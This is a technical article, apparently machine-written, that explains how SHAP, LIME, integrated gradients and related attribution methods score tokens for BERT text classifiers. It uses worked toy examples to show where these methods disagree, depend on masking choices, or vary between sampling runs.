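# Post-hoc attribution for text classifiers: what SHAP, DecompX and related methods compute, and where they mislead

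## Text classifiers, token scores and what faithfulness means

A text classifier sorts pieces of text into a fixed set of classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative, online comments into toxic and harmless, or legal complaints by the article of law they invoke. Many of today's classifiers are versions of BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018, trained further on labelled examples. Such a classifier outputs a class and a probability, but no reason for them. Post-hoc attribution methods try to explain a prediction without changing the finished model. They give each word, or piece of a word, a number for its contribution to that prediction, which software usually displays as coloured highlighting over the text. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and DecompX are methods of this kind, and they can disagree badly about the same prediction.

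These classifiers are still useful even now that large chat models are available. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared the two on accuracy, cost and response time across four benchmark datasets. With all three taken into account, fine-tuned BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and DistilBERT did better than large models prompted with few or no examples.

### From a review to a probability

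BERT first splits text into tokens, the units it works with, from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rarer ones break into pieces. The review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good." becomes thirteen tokens, counting punctuation. BERT adds a special token called [CLS] at the front and a separator at the end, which makes fifteen.

Each token then becomes an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in the base-size model that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token, one for its position, and one for which of two texts it belongs to. In a single review, this third vector is the same for every token.

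The fifteen vectors pass through twelve layers, each with two parts. For every position, the self-attention part computes weights over all fifteen positions and uses them to mix in information from those positions. The vector at "good" can therefore take in information from "very" and "movie". The feed-forward part then passes each vector separately through a small nonlinear network. Both parts add their result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. By the end, the vector at "good" contains some information from the whole sentence.

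For classification only one of the fifteen final vectors counts, the one at [CLS]. Call it C. The classification head is a table of weights W with one row of 768 numbers per class, and multiplying it by C gives one raw score per class, the logit. This head is the only new part that fine-tuning adds, as Devlin and colleagues point out, though the extra training adjusts all 110 million or so of the model's parameters. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For two classes with logits z₁ and z₂, it is

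p₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂).

If the positive class has a logit of 2 and the negative class −1, the gap is 3 and the probability of "positive" is about 95.3%. Doubling the gap to 6 raises the probability only to about 99.8%. A word can therefore add a lot to the logit and almost nothing to the probability, so it matters whether an attribution method explains the logit or the probability.

Nothing in C records which of its 768 numbers came from which word, so attribution methods have to reconstruct that or work around it. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) writes f(t) for the predicted class's score on a text t of T tokens, and writes an attribution as a list φ₁, …, φ_T with one number per token. Some methods give signed numbers, positive if the token pushed towards the class and negative if it pushed against it, while others give only a size.

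Many methods also need a baseline, something to stand in for an absent token. With it comes a bookkeeping rule, completeness: the attributions should add up to the difference between the score of the real text and the score of the baseline text b,

φ₁ + … + φ_T = f(t) − f(b).

Tabular data sometimes offers a natural baseline, such as the average age of the customers, but text does not. Researchers instead use a vector of zeros, the token for unknown words, or [MASK], the placeholder for words that BERT had to guess in its original training. Devlin and colleagues note that [MASK] does not occur during fine-tuning, the classifier's last round of training, so an attribution method that inserts it gives the classifier a token it was not fine-tuned on.

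### Convincing and correct

People tend to judge a highlight by whether it looks right. On this review they expect colour on "nice" and "very good", so they readily accept a heat-map that puts it there. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two properties that people confuse when they judge this way. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model arrived at its prediction. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, where a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend mistakes a convincing explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

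Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users soon make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the scores have nothing to do with what the classifier computed. No real method is this extreme, but any correlation between tidy highlights and correct predictions will have some of the same effect. They conclude that neither a user study nor a comparison with words marked by human annotators can establish faithfulness. The annotators' words show what a good model should use, but an attribution method must also explain models that get a review wrong.

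*Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the Learning Interpretability Tool, Google's open-source software for inspecting language models, gives a milder example from a real classifier. The classifier had learned sentiment from SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, and it labelled a sentence about an actress's performance as negative. Two gradient-based methods gave "actress" and "her" considerable weight towards that label. Changing the words to "actor" and "his" left the prediction the same and barely changed the confidence or the token scores, which suggests that the model was responding to something at those positions other than gender. The scores may have been accurate measurements, but reading them as evidence of sexism would still have been wrong, at least for this sentence.

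Every test of faithfulness rests on an assumption, because there is no record of the model's "true reasoning" to compare an explanation with. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, and so should receive the same explanations. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so erasing the important ones should change the prediction. All three are questionable. Two models can surely reach the same answer by different reasoning, and the words in "not very good" do not contribute independently.

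Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since researchers assess it through different proxies whose results can vary by task and model. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will fail on some input, and finding one such input proves little. Users need to know how faithful a method is for a given task and kind of input.

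### Four questions about one word

Much of the disagreement between methods starts before any test of faithfulness, with the word "contribution". It can refer to the answer to at least four questions about a token:

- What changes if the token is hidden?
- What does it add on average, across many partial versions of the text?
- How does the output respond to a tiny change in the token's embedding?
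- What share of the final sum does it carry?

Simple masking measures how the prediction changes when a token is hidden. SHAP estimates the average effect of adding the token to partial versions of the text, and LIME fits a simple model to the predictions on such partial texts. Gradients measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and integrated gradients add up these responses along a path from a baseline to the real text. DecompX tracks each token's share of the internal vectors through to the logits, which splits each logit into contributions from the tokens.

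These questions can have different correct answers for the same model and input, even when the model is not a neural network. *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy sentiment model with four rules. A review scores 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. The review above scores 0.9.

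| Word | Drop in score when hidden | Average contribution over partial texts |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.2 | 0.417 |
| nice | 0 | 0.367 |
| very | 0.2 | 0.116 |

Hiding "nice" leaves the score unchanged, because "very good" is still there. Hiding "very" lowers the score to 0.7, so by this measure "very" matters more than "nice". The averages reverse that order and give "nice" about three times as much credit as "very".

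To see why, we can reveal the three words one at a time, in each of the six possible orders, and note how much "nice" adds to the score. In two orders it comes first and raises the score from 0 to 0.7. In one it follows only "very", which scores 0 alone, and again adds 0.7. In one it follows only "good" and adds 0.1. In the remaining two it comes last and adds nothing. The total is 2.2, and dividing by the six orders gives 0.367. This is the Shapley value, which SHAP estimates. It credits "nice" for what the word would add in artificially shortened versions of the review.

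The other two questions have different answers again. In a model made of if-rules, a tiny change to the input never switches a rule on or off, so the score's sensitivity to every word is zero. Real classifiers come close to this when their predictions are very confident. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial warns that gradients can then shrink towards zero, and that there is no simple way to tell a token that has no influence from one whose gradient has flattened out. The toy model also has no final sum to divide into shares. The nearest equivalent is to credit the rule that fired, which gives all the credit to "very" and "good" together and none to "nice", but doesn't determine how those two words should split it.

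These figures are all correct, but it is misleading to read one as another, and even good documentation makes this mistake easy. The same tutorial explains a positive score, for any method, as meaning that removing the token should lower the model's confidence. But "nice" has a Shapley value of 0.367, and removing it does not lower the model's confidence.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values disagree even on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Camburu and colleagues cite this example from the paper in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. The first number is always the smaller one on the straight path from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients assign it the whole result. Shapley values give each number half, because raising only one of them leaves the minimum at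 zero. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the preference for one answer over the other subjective.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue similarly in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that when two explanations differ, asking which is correct is usually an ill-posed question, because each follows from its own assumptions about what absence means and what to compare with. They are right, but a method can still be wrong once the question is specified. For example, whether deleting "nice" would change the prediction has exactly one right answer. If deleting it would not change the prediction, a method that ranks "nice" near the top misleads a developer who asked that question.

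### Where would "eastwood" rank?

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how attribution methods can disagree. It compares four common methods on a BERT sentiment classifier, using one SST-2 sentence that contains the name "eastwood". The size of the gradient, an unsigned measure, ranked "eastwood" highest, the gradient multiplied by the embedding ranked it lowest, and integrated gradients ranked it in the middle. LIME ranked it highest according to the figure caption in the 2021 paper, but mid-range according to a 2022 blog post by Filippova and Ebert with the same title. LIME relies on random samples and a choice of masking token, so a different run or setting could explain the discrepancy.

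Part of such a conflict may be only apparent, because a signed ranking puts the tokens that push hardest against the class last, while an unsigned method could rank those same tokens first. Even so, Bastings and colleagues observe that a developer who suspects the classifier has learned to associate certain names with good reviews could not tell whether the sentence supports the suspicion or counts against it. Such disagreement is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

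Developers with such suspicions are among the main users of highlights. They look for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but should not decide it. Filippova and Ebert mention sentiment classifiers for which "7 out of 10" is enough for a positive prediction, even after someone has rewritten the rest of the review to be negative, and toxicity detectors that treat words for identity groups as signs of abuse. High accuracy on a standard test set does not reveal these shortcuts, because the test set usually contains the same patterns. Engineers also use highlights after a failure in production to find the words behind a wrong label.

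Auditors have more at stake, because the person affected by a prediction may never see how the model works. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) studied SHAP explanations of LegalBERT, a BERT variant for legal text, on 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They warn that an unfaithful explanation can make biased reasoning look principled. About 80% of the training documents exceed the model's 512-token limit, so the researchers kept only the first 256 and last 256 tokens of these longer documents. SHAP therefore cannot highlight the middle of a long case, however important it was to the court, because the classifier never received it.

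El Kacemi and colleagues then added a penalty during fine-tuning to try to weaken social stereotypes in the model. The model's predictions became no fairer across demographic groups, but its SHAP explanations became less faithful on one of the two measures in all five training runs. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. An auditor who took the change in the explanations as a sign of a change in fairness would have been wrong. El Kacemi and colleagues recommend measuring fairness directly.

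## SHAP and LIME: scoring words by hiding other words

SHAP and LIME run a classifier on many copies of a text, each with different words hidden, and compute a score for every word from the outputs. In their general form they need no gradients or internal vectors, so they can explain even a commercial classifier that returns only a score for each class. Their word scores don't always agree, because the two methods weight the copies differently and because users replace hidden words with different things.

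### The value of a partial text

The value function v(S) is the classifier's score when only the tokens in the set S are visible. The score is v(∅) when every token is hidden and v(N) for the full text, where N is the set of all n tokens. The choice of how to hide tokens determines v for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, and Shapley values depend only on these scores.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed these values in 1953 as a fair way for players in a cooperative game to divide what they earn together. Here the tokens are the players and they divide v(N) − v(∅). Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the review "not bad" these scores, with higher numbers more positive:

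| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −1 |
| "bad" | −2 |
| "not bad" | +1 |

The two words can be revealed in either order. If "not" comes first, it contributes −1, and "bad" then raises the score from −1 to +1, a contribution of +2. If "bad" comes first, it contributes −2, and "not" then contributes +3. The averages are +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad", which add up to the review's score of +1.

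Yet hiding "bad" lowers the score by 2, and hiding "not" lowers it by 3. Adding "bad" before "not" lowers the score by 2, while adding it after "not" raises the score by 2. Anyone who saw "bad" uncoloured in a heat-map would probably conclude, wrongly, that the classifier ignores it.

For longer texts the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out token i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the probability that exactly the tokens in S come before i in a random order.

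Shapley values average over many partial texts because hiding each word in turn can miss words that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate the problem with the Boolean expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. If either digit is hidden, the answer is still 1, so both digits appear irrelevant. The same can happen with a review that calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", since either word may be enough. Shapley values avoid this by also considering the cases in which the other word is hidden. In Štrumbelj and Kononenko's version, a hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected answer with both hidden is 3/4. Revealing both digits raises it to 1, and each digit gets half of the increase, or 1/8.

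Shapley showed that only one way of dividing the total follows all four of these rules: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each player's shares from the two games are added together. A word that sometimes changes the result can also get a score of zero, as "bad" did in the example above.

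Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and proved a similar result for explanations that score each feature and add up the scores. Only Shapley values match the model's output exactly, give absent features zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This is the main theoretical argument for SHAP, and it is a good one. But as Sarpong and Commey point out, the theorem takes the value function as given, so it can't show which way of hiding words is right.

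### Averaging over random orders

The thirteen-token review from the previous section has 8,192 partial versions, which a computer could still run through. At 30 tokens there are more than a billion. Most software therefore estimates the values from a sample, and the most direct way is to sample the orders, as Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, proposed for games in general:

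1. Draw a random order of the tokens.
2. Start with every token hidden and reveal them one at a time in that order, running the classifier after each step.
3. Credit each token with the change in score when it appears.
4. Repeat for m orders and average each token's credits.

This is Shapley value sampling, or SVS. It takes about one model call per token per order. The exact number for n tokens and m orders is m(n − 1) + 2, because all orders share the same blank starting text and full final text. For 13 tokens and 25 orders, that makes 302 calls.

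Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm needs more classifier calls because it draws a new order for each token and runs the classifier twice, once with that token hidden and once with it visible. The same 25 samples per token would take 650 calls. The algorithm also fills the hidden features with randomly drawn values, which adds a second source of variation.

Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are right on average, and their typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. For a classifier that outputs a probability, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that about 65,000 samples per feature would keep 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values, even in the worst case. In their experiments on small artificial datasets, about a thousand per feature was enough for a reasonably low error. Those datasets had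 at most eight features, though, and a film review can easily have two hundred tokens.

The "not bad" game shows how rough a small sample can be. A single order gives the two words either −1 and +2 or +3 and −2, never the correct +1 and 0. Four random orders give the correct scores only if they split evenly between the two possibilities, which happens three times in eight. The scores add up to exactly +1 in every case, so checking completeness does not detect sampling error in SVS. On real reviews, the scores can change considerably with the random seed.

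### The same values from a regression

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates all the scores at once. It makes randomly masked copies of the text and describes each by a row of ones and zeros, z₁ to zₙ, with 1 for a visible token. It then fits a linear formula to the classifier's scores,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

by choosing the φs that minimise the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) [ v(z) − g(z) ]².

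A copy with s visible tokens has the weight

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens out of n. If no token or every token is visible, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. KernelSHAP handles these two cases as constraints that the fit must meet exactly: φ₀ = v(∅), and φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅).

Copies with almost everything hidden or almost everything visible get the largest weights. Among thirteen tokens, a copy that shows only "good" has a weight of 1/13, while a copy that shows six particular tokens has a weight of 1/6,006. But there are 1,716 ways to pick six tokens, so the combined weight of the six-token copies is still significant.

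In the "not bad" game each one-word copy has a weight of 1/2, and the constraint is φ_not + φ_bad = 1. The error to minimise is

½(−1 − φ_not)² + ½(−2 − φ_bad)².

Substituting 1 − φ_not for φ_bad turns this into ½(φ_not + 1)² + ½(φ_not − 3)², which is smallest at φ_not = 1. φ_bad is then 0, so the regression gives the Shapley values. But the fitted formula predicts +1 for "not" alone and 0 for "bad" alone, both too high by 2. Although the Shapley values are exact, the linear formula they define describes this classifier poorly because it has no term for the interaction between the two words.

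KernelSHAP gives exact Shapley values when it uses all 2ⁿ copies and an estimate when it uses fewer. The constraint on the sum applies in both cases, so here too completeness doesn't show how large the sampling error is. Zafar and colleagues mention a rule of thumb in the SHAP library for the number of copies. They print it as 2ⁿ + 2,048 for n tokens, which must be a misprint, since only 2ⁿ copies exist. A rule of 2n + 2,048 makes more sense. It gives 2,074 copies for the thirteen-token review and 2,448 for a 200-token one, so the sample hardly grows as the text gets longer.

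Lundberg and Lee argue that the regression needs fewer model calls than sampling orders for similar accuracy. In an earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they tested a version of it on two decision trees, one that used all of its 10 features and one that used only 3 of 100. Its estimates were much more accurate than averages over orders. This result may not carry over to text, because BERT differs greatly from a decision tree that uses three features. In BERT, almost any word can alter the effect of another.

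The same sample size can require very different amounts of computation in the two methods. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), SVS-25 uses 25 orders, while KS-25 is KernelSHAP with 25 masked copies. For a 200-token review, SVS-25 needs nearly 5,000 model calls and KS-25 needs about 25, so comparing them at "25 samples" gives SVS roughly two hundred times as much computation.

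### LIME and the width of its kernel

LIME is a year older than SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also proposed fitting a linear formula to a classifier's scores on partial texts, but with the aim of describing how the classifier behaves near one particular text. For each copy, LIME picks at random how many words to keep and then which ones. It weights the copy by its similarity to the original,

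π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²),

where D is the distance between the two, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the cosine distance. LIME then selects the K most useful words with a penalised regression and fits their weights by least squares. All other words get no score at all, so a blank word in a LIME heat-map may simply have missed the cut.

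Ribeiro and colleagues also treat the text as a bag of words, so a word is either present everywhere it occurs or absent everywhere. In the review "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good.", "was" appears twice but gets one score, because LIME removes both occurrences together. SHAP scores each occurrence separately.

Lundberg and Lee observe that Ribeiro and colleagues chose LIME's weights by judgement, and that with these choices the regression does not recover the Shapley values. The size of the discrepancy depends on σ. The table below applies LIME's weighting to the "not bad" game, using all four versions of the review, no limit on the number of words and a distance of 1 for the blank version.

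| Measure | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when hidden | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0 |
| LIME weighting, σ = 1 | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| LIME weighting, σ = 0.5 | 2.84 | 1.84 |

With a narrow kernel, the blank version gets almost no weight, and the scores come close to the drops from hiding one word. With a very wide kernel, they approach the Shapley values, though this is peculiar to two-word texts. Few users look at the kernel width, but it determines which of these two quantities the scores are closer to. The scores also violate completeness. At σ = 1, the fitted formula gives the full review 0.32, while the classifier gave it 1.

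Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits the sampled copies and showing the user the result. This is good advice for SHAP too, since a user who saw the poor fit would have had reason to doubt the score for "bad".

LIME was useful on the kind of classifier Ribeiro and colleagues used to demonstrate it. They trained a model to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of new posts from the same collection. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Because this model ignored word order, a post with some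 words deleted was still an ordinary input. With BERT, however, deleting words can produce a sentence unlike anything in its training data.

### How the SHAP library groups words

With default settings, the SHAP library may use neither SVS nor KernelSHAP on a text classifier. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) describes SHAP as now a family of algorithms, some of which use a neural network's internals. For text, an older copy of SHAP's *_explainer.py* automatically picks the Partition explainer, as does ferret, a separate toolkit for explaining text classifiers.

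The Partition explainer arranges the tokens in a tree, with the whole text at the top and single tokens at the bottom. Each group splits into two smaller groups of neighbouring tokens. At each split, the explainer measures how much each group adds to the score when the other is hidden and when it is visible, then averages the two results. It then divides each group in the same way. The resulting scores are called Owen values, another concept from game theory. According to the SHAP documentation, the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of tokens if the tree is balanced, whereas exact Shapley values require exponentially many.

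The price is that the scores depend on the tree. Suppose a classifier adds one point towards "negative" if it sees the complete phrase "waste of time", and nothing for any part of it. The three words are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are equal. Their Owen values are not:

| Grouping | "waste" | "of" | "time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley values) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| "waste of" + "time" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
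| "waste" + "of time" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. A developer could conclude from the second row that "time" is the key word, when its score is higher only because it has a group to itself.

Grouping makes sense because words work together in phrases. According to the documentation, a group of closely related features gets the credit it would have had as a single unit, regardless of how the explainer breaks it up. Users can also supply their own tree. Zafar and colleagues computed SHAP values for whole sentences, hiding each sentence as a block, so a ten-sentence review has only 1,024 partial versions, however many tokens it contains. They also describe adding up the token scores within each sentence, which can give different results because those scores are computed from texts that include many half-hidden sentences.

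One run of the Partition explainer shows how the groups can affect a heat-map. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a developer's notes in Chinese on versions 0.39 and 0.40 of the library, traces the run on the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." Despite the sarcasm, the classifier, a DistilBERT trained on film reviews, gave "positive" a probability of 99.98%. The scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "positive" to the probability of "negative".

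The explainer first split the sentence after the exclamation mark. The second half, "if you have no taste.", lowered the log-odds by 2.34 when the first half was masked and raised them by 0.33 when it was visible. The explainer spread the average, about −1.00, evenly over the six tokens, so "no", "taste" and even the full stop each got −0.167. In the first half, "great" and "movie" both got 3.89. These ties arose because the library, by default, made at most about 500 model calls and, when these ran out, shared the credit of any undivided group equally among its tokens. They do not show that "movie" was as positive as "great" to the classifier. Newer versions may behave differently, but identical scores on neighbouring words are a good reason to raise the limit and run the explanation again.

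Even without ties, such scores are easy to misread. In *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, an example from SHAP's documentation, a BERT emotion classifier predicts sadness for "i didnt feel humiliated" with a probability above 99%. "Humiliated" scores +6.54, "feel" +1.22 and "didnt" −0.09. The near-zero score for "didnt" may mean that the classifier ignores negation, but it could also be the average of large effects that cancel out, as it was for "bad". Running the classifier without "didnt" would show whether the word affects this prediction.

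### What stands in for a hidden word

Hiding a token requires some kind of baseline, or stand-in, and researchers and software have made quite different choices:

| Treatment of hidden words | Example | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| [PAD] | Yang and colleagues | the token that normally fills up short texts |
| [MASK] | SHAP library, if the tokenizer has this token | a placeholder from BERT's original training |
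| unknown token | Zafar and colleagues | the token for text outside the vocabulary |
| deletion | Ribeiro and colleagues | a shorter text |
| random values | Štrumbelj and Kononenko | other values of the same feature |

Each choice defines a different value function and therefore a different game with its own correct Shapley values. Suppose the scores in the "not bad" example came from deleting the hidden word. If the developer used [MASK] instead, the classifier might score "[MASK] bad" at −1, where it scored "bad" at −2, perhaps because the mask could be hiding a "not". If the other three scores stayed the same, the Shapley value of "not" would fall from +1 to +0.5, and that of "bad" would rise from 0 to +0.5. More sampling would not remove this difference, because both pairs of values are correct for their own game.

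A stand-in also may not be neutral. In the "great movie" run, the DistilBERT classifier gave the sentence a 33% probability of being positive when all eleven tokens were masked. The token scores therefore account for the rise from 33%, not from 50%. If the classifier had rated the fully masked sentence strongly negative, the scores would have added up to a larger total.

SHAP scores also depend on small technical settings. If a tokenizer has no mask token, the SHAP library inserts three dots instead. This should apply to the emotion example, which uses a custom tokenizer, so "didnt" and "humiliated" would have been compared with dots. Another option replaces a whole run of hidden tokens with a single mask, which shortens the text. BERT software usually excludes [PAD] tokens through an attention mask, as the code in the emotion example does, but if a script computes that mask before hiding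 the words, the model will process each [PAD] as an ordinary token. Two papers that both report "SHAP values for BERT" may therefore have measured different things, and neither set of scores can be reproduced without these details.

None of these fixed stand-ins quite matches the original definition of SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the visible features, averaged over the values the hidden features could take. To make this computable, they suggest treating the features as independent, so that hidden values can be drawn from other examples regardless of the visible ones. A further shortcut, exact only if the model is linear, replaces each hidden feature with its average. These simplifications don't suit BERT, because words depend on one another, the model is nonlinear, and words have no average. According to its documentation, SHAP's text masker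 returns "a single sample, so there is no expectation averaging", which makes v(S) the model's output for one particular blanked-out text.

### Texts that nobody would write

A more basic problem with both fixed stand-ins and random words is that nearly all the masked texts are unlike anything the classifier was trained on. A token is equally likely to come at any point in a random order, so when "good" appears in the thirteen-token review, at least half of the other twelve tokens are still hidden in seven cases out of thirteen. The classifier may be scoring something like "[MASK] movie [MASK] [MASK], [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] it [MASK] [MASK] good [MASK]". It learned nothing in fine-tuning about how to treat such strings, but it still outputs scores for them, and the Shapley value includes these scores just as it does those for readable texts.

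The scores still correctly describe how the classifier responds to masked inputs, and a developer checking it for shortcuts may want to know that one word triggers a prediction even among gibberish. The objection is that users of highlights mostly care about the classifier's behaviour on real reviews, and its reaction to a string of masks could be an accident of training that never affects any real prediction.

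An obvious fix is to fill the gaps with plausible words. To find v(S), one could keep the visible tokens, have a language model complete the text in several natural ways, run the classifier on each completion, and average the scores. For "not ___", the completions might include "bad", "great" and "worth seeing". This is much closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition, which Sarpong and Commey call the conditional value function. However, ten completions per partial text require ten times as many model calls, and the scores now depend on the language model's guesses as well as on the classifier.

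Plausible replacements also change the meaning of the scores. Suppose half the reviews in a collection mention Clint Eastwood, always by his full name, and a classifier outputs 1 if it sees "Eastwood" and 0 otherwise. If both words are hidden, half of the plausible completions contain the name, so the expected output is 0.5. If "Clint" is visible, every plausible completion adds "Eastwood", so the expected output rises to 1, even though the classifier never uses the word "Clint".

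| | "Clint" | "Eastwood" |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words drawn independently | 0 | 0.5 |
| Hidden words drawn to fit the visible ones | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With plausible replacements, "Clint" gets half the credit because it makes the next word predictable. This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a player who never changes the result gets nothing, because the result is now the average output over possible completions, and "Clint" changes that average. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two value functions agree only if the features are independent, and words in a sentence never are.

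Plausible replacements suit someone who wants to know which words help predict the classifier's output, given how people actually write. They are a poor choice for an auditor who wants to know which words the classifier uses, because a harmless word could be highlighted because it often appears near a name or an insult. A fixed stand-in avoids this problem, but its scores are based on texts that no reviewer would submit. An auditor can at least repeat the analysis with a second stand-in and treat any word whose score changes sign as undecided.

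## Explaining the same review twice: how unstable sampled SHAP values are

Two SHAP runs on the same review can highlight different words, even when the classifier, its prediction and the stand-in for hidden words stay the same. The runs differ only in the random seed, a number that determines which orders or masked copies the software draws. Yang and colleagues found that, for BERT classifiers and the sample sizes researchers commonly use with KernelSHAP, the second explanation often had little in common with the first.

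### Five explanations of each text

Yang and colleagues drew 500 texts with balanced labels from each of two datasets. Yelp-Polarity contains positive and negative customer reviews. MNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For each dataset, they used a publicly available fine-tuned BERT, replaced hidden tokens with [PAD] and explained every text five times, each with a different seed. They then compared the runs in pairs. A rank correlation of 0 would mean that the two runs' rankings were unrelated.

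| Method | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top-5 tokens shared | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top-5 tokens shared | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS-25 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.92 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| KS-200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.47 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.04 |
| KS-2000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.40 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.39 |
| KS-8000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.29 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.48 |
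| SVS-25 | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.72 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.07 |

With 200 masked copies of a Yelp review, two KernelSHAP runs shared about one of their top five tokens. That is better than chance, which would give an average overlap of 0.2 tokens for a 120-token review. But a developer who looks only at the most darkly highlighted words would see mostly different ones in the second run. Even with 2,000 copies, the correlation between runs fell just short of 0.4, which Yang and colleagues treat as the threshold for moderate agreement.

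SVS-25 looks like a bargain next to KS-8000, but as the running times show, an order takes far more computation than a masked copy. On MNLI, KS-8000 was slightly more stable than SVS-25 and took 30% less time. On Yelp it ranked the whole text less consistently but the top five tokens slightly more so. The table therefore gives little reason to think that sampling orders is inherently more stable. (The paper's introduction gives 183 seconds as KernelSHAP's time, but in the results that figure belongs to SVS-25.)

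The two methods seem to approach the same values. If two noisy measurements of one quantity have independent errors, the correlation between them should be about √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are each method's correlation with its own reruns. For KS-8000 and SVS-25 on Yelp, this gives √(0.63 × 0.84) ≈ 0.73, and Yang and colleagues measured 0.70. For MNLI, the rule gives 0.75, and they measured 0.74. The rule is only approximate for rankings, but this close agreement suggests that nearly all the disagreement between the two methods is sampling noise. The rule also implies that a single SVS-25 run on Yelp correlates at about 0.92 with the fully converged ranking, and a single KS-200 run at only about 0.4.

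Comparing the sizes of the scores instead of their order can hide this instability. The mean squared difference between two KS-25 runs on Yelp rounds to 0.00, the lowest of all the settings, although their rankings are almost unrelated. Twenty-five copies are too few to determine a hundred scores, so the regression probably returned very small scores, which cannot differ by much. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. On tabular data such as loan applications, small distances between scores could hide large changes in the top features.

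Sampled SHAP values are less stable for longer texts, and Yang and colleagues saw a marked loss of stability at only 20 tokens. They attribute this to the large effect that single words and short phrases can have on the label. A longer text contains many more of these phrases, so a fixed number of copies tests each one less often.

### The noise in one word

The "not bad" game from the previous section shows how this noise arises. In a random order, "bad" is equally likely to contribute −2 or +2, so its contributions have a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over 25 orders leaves a standard error of

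2 / √25 = 0.4

around a true value of 0.

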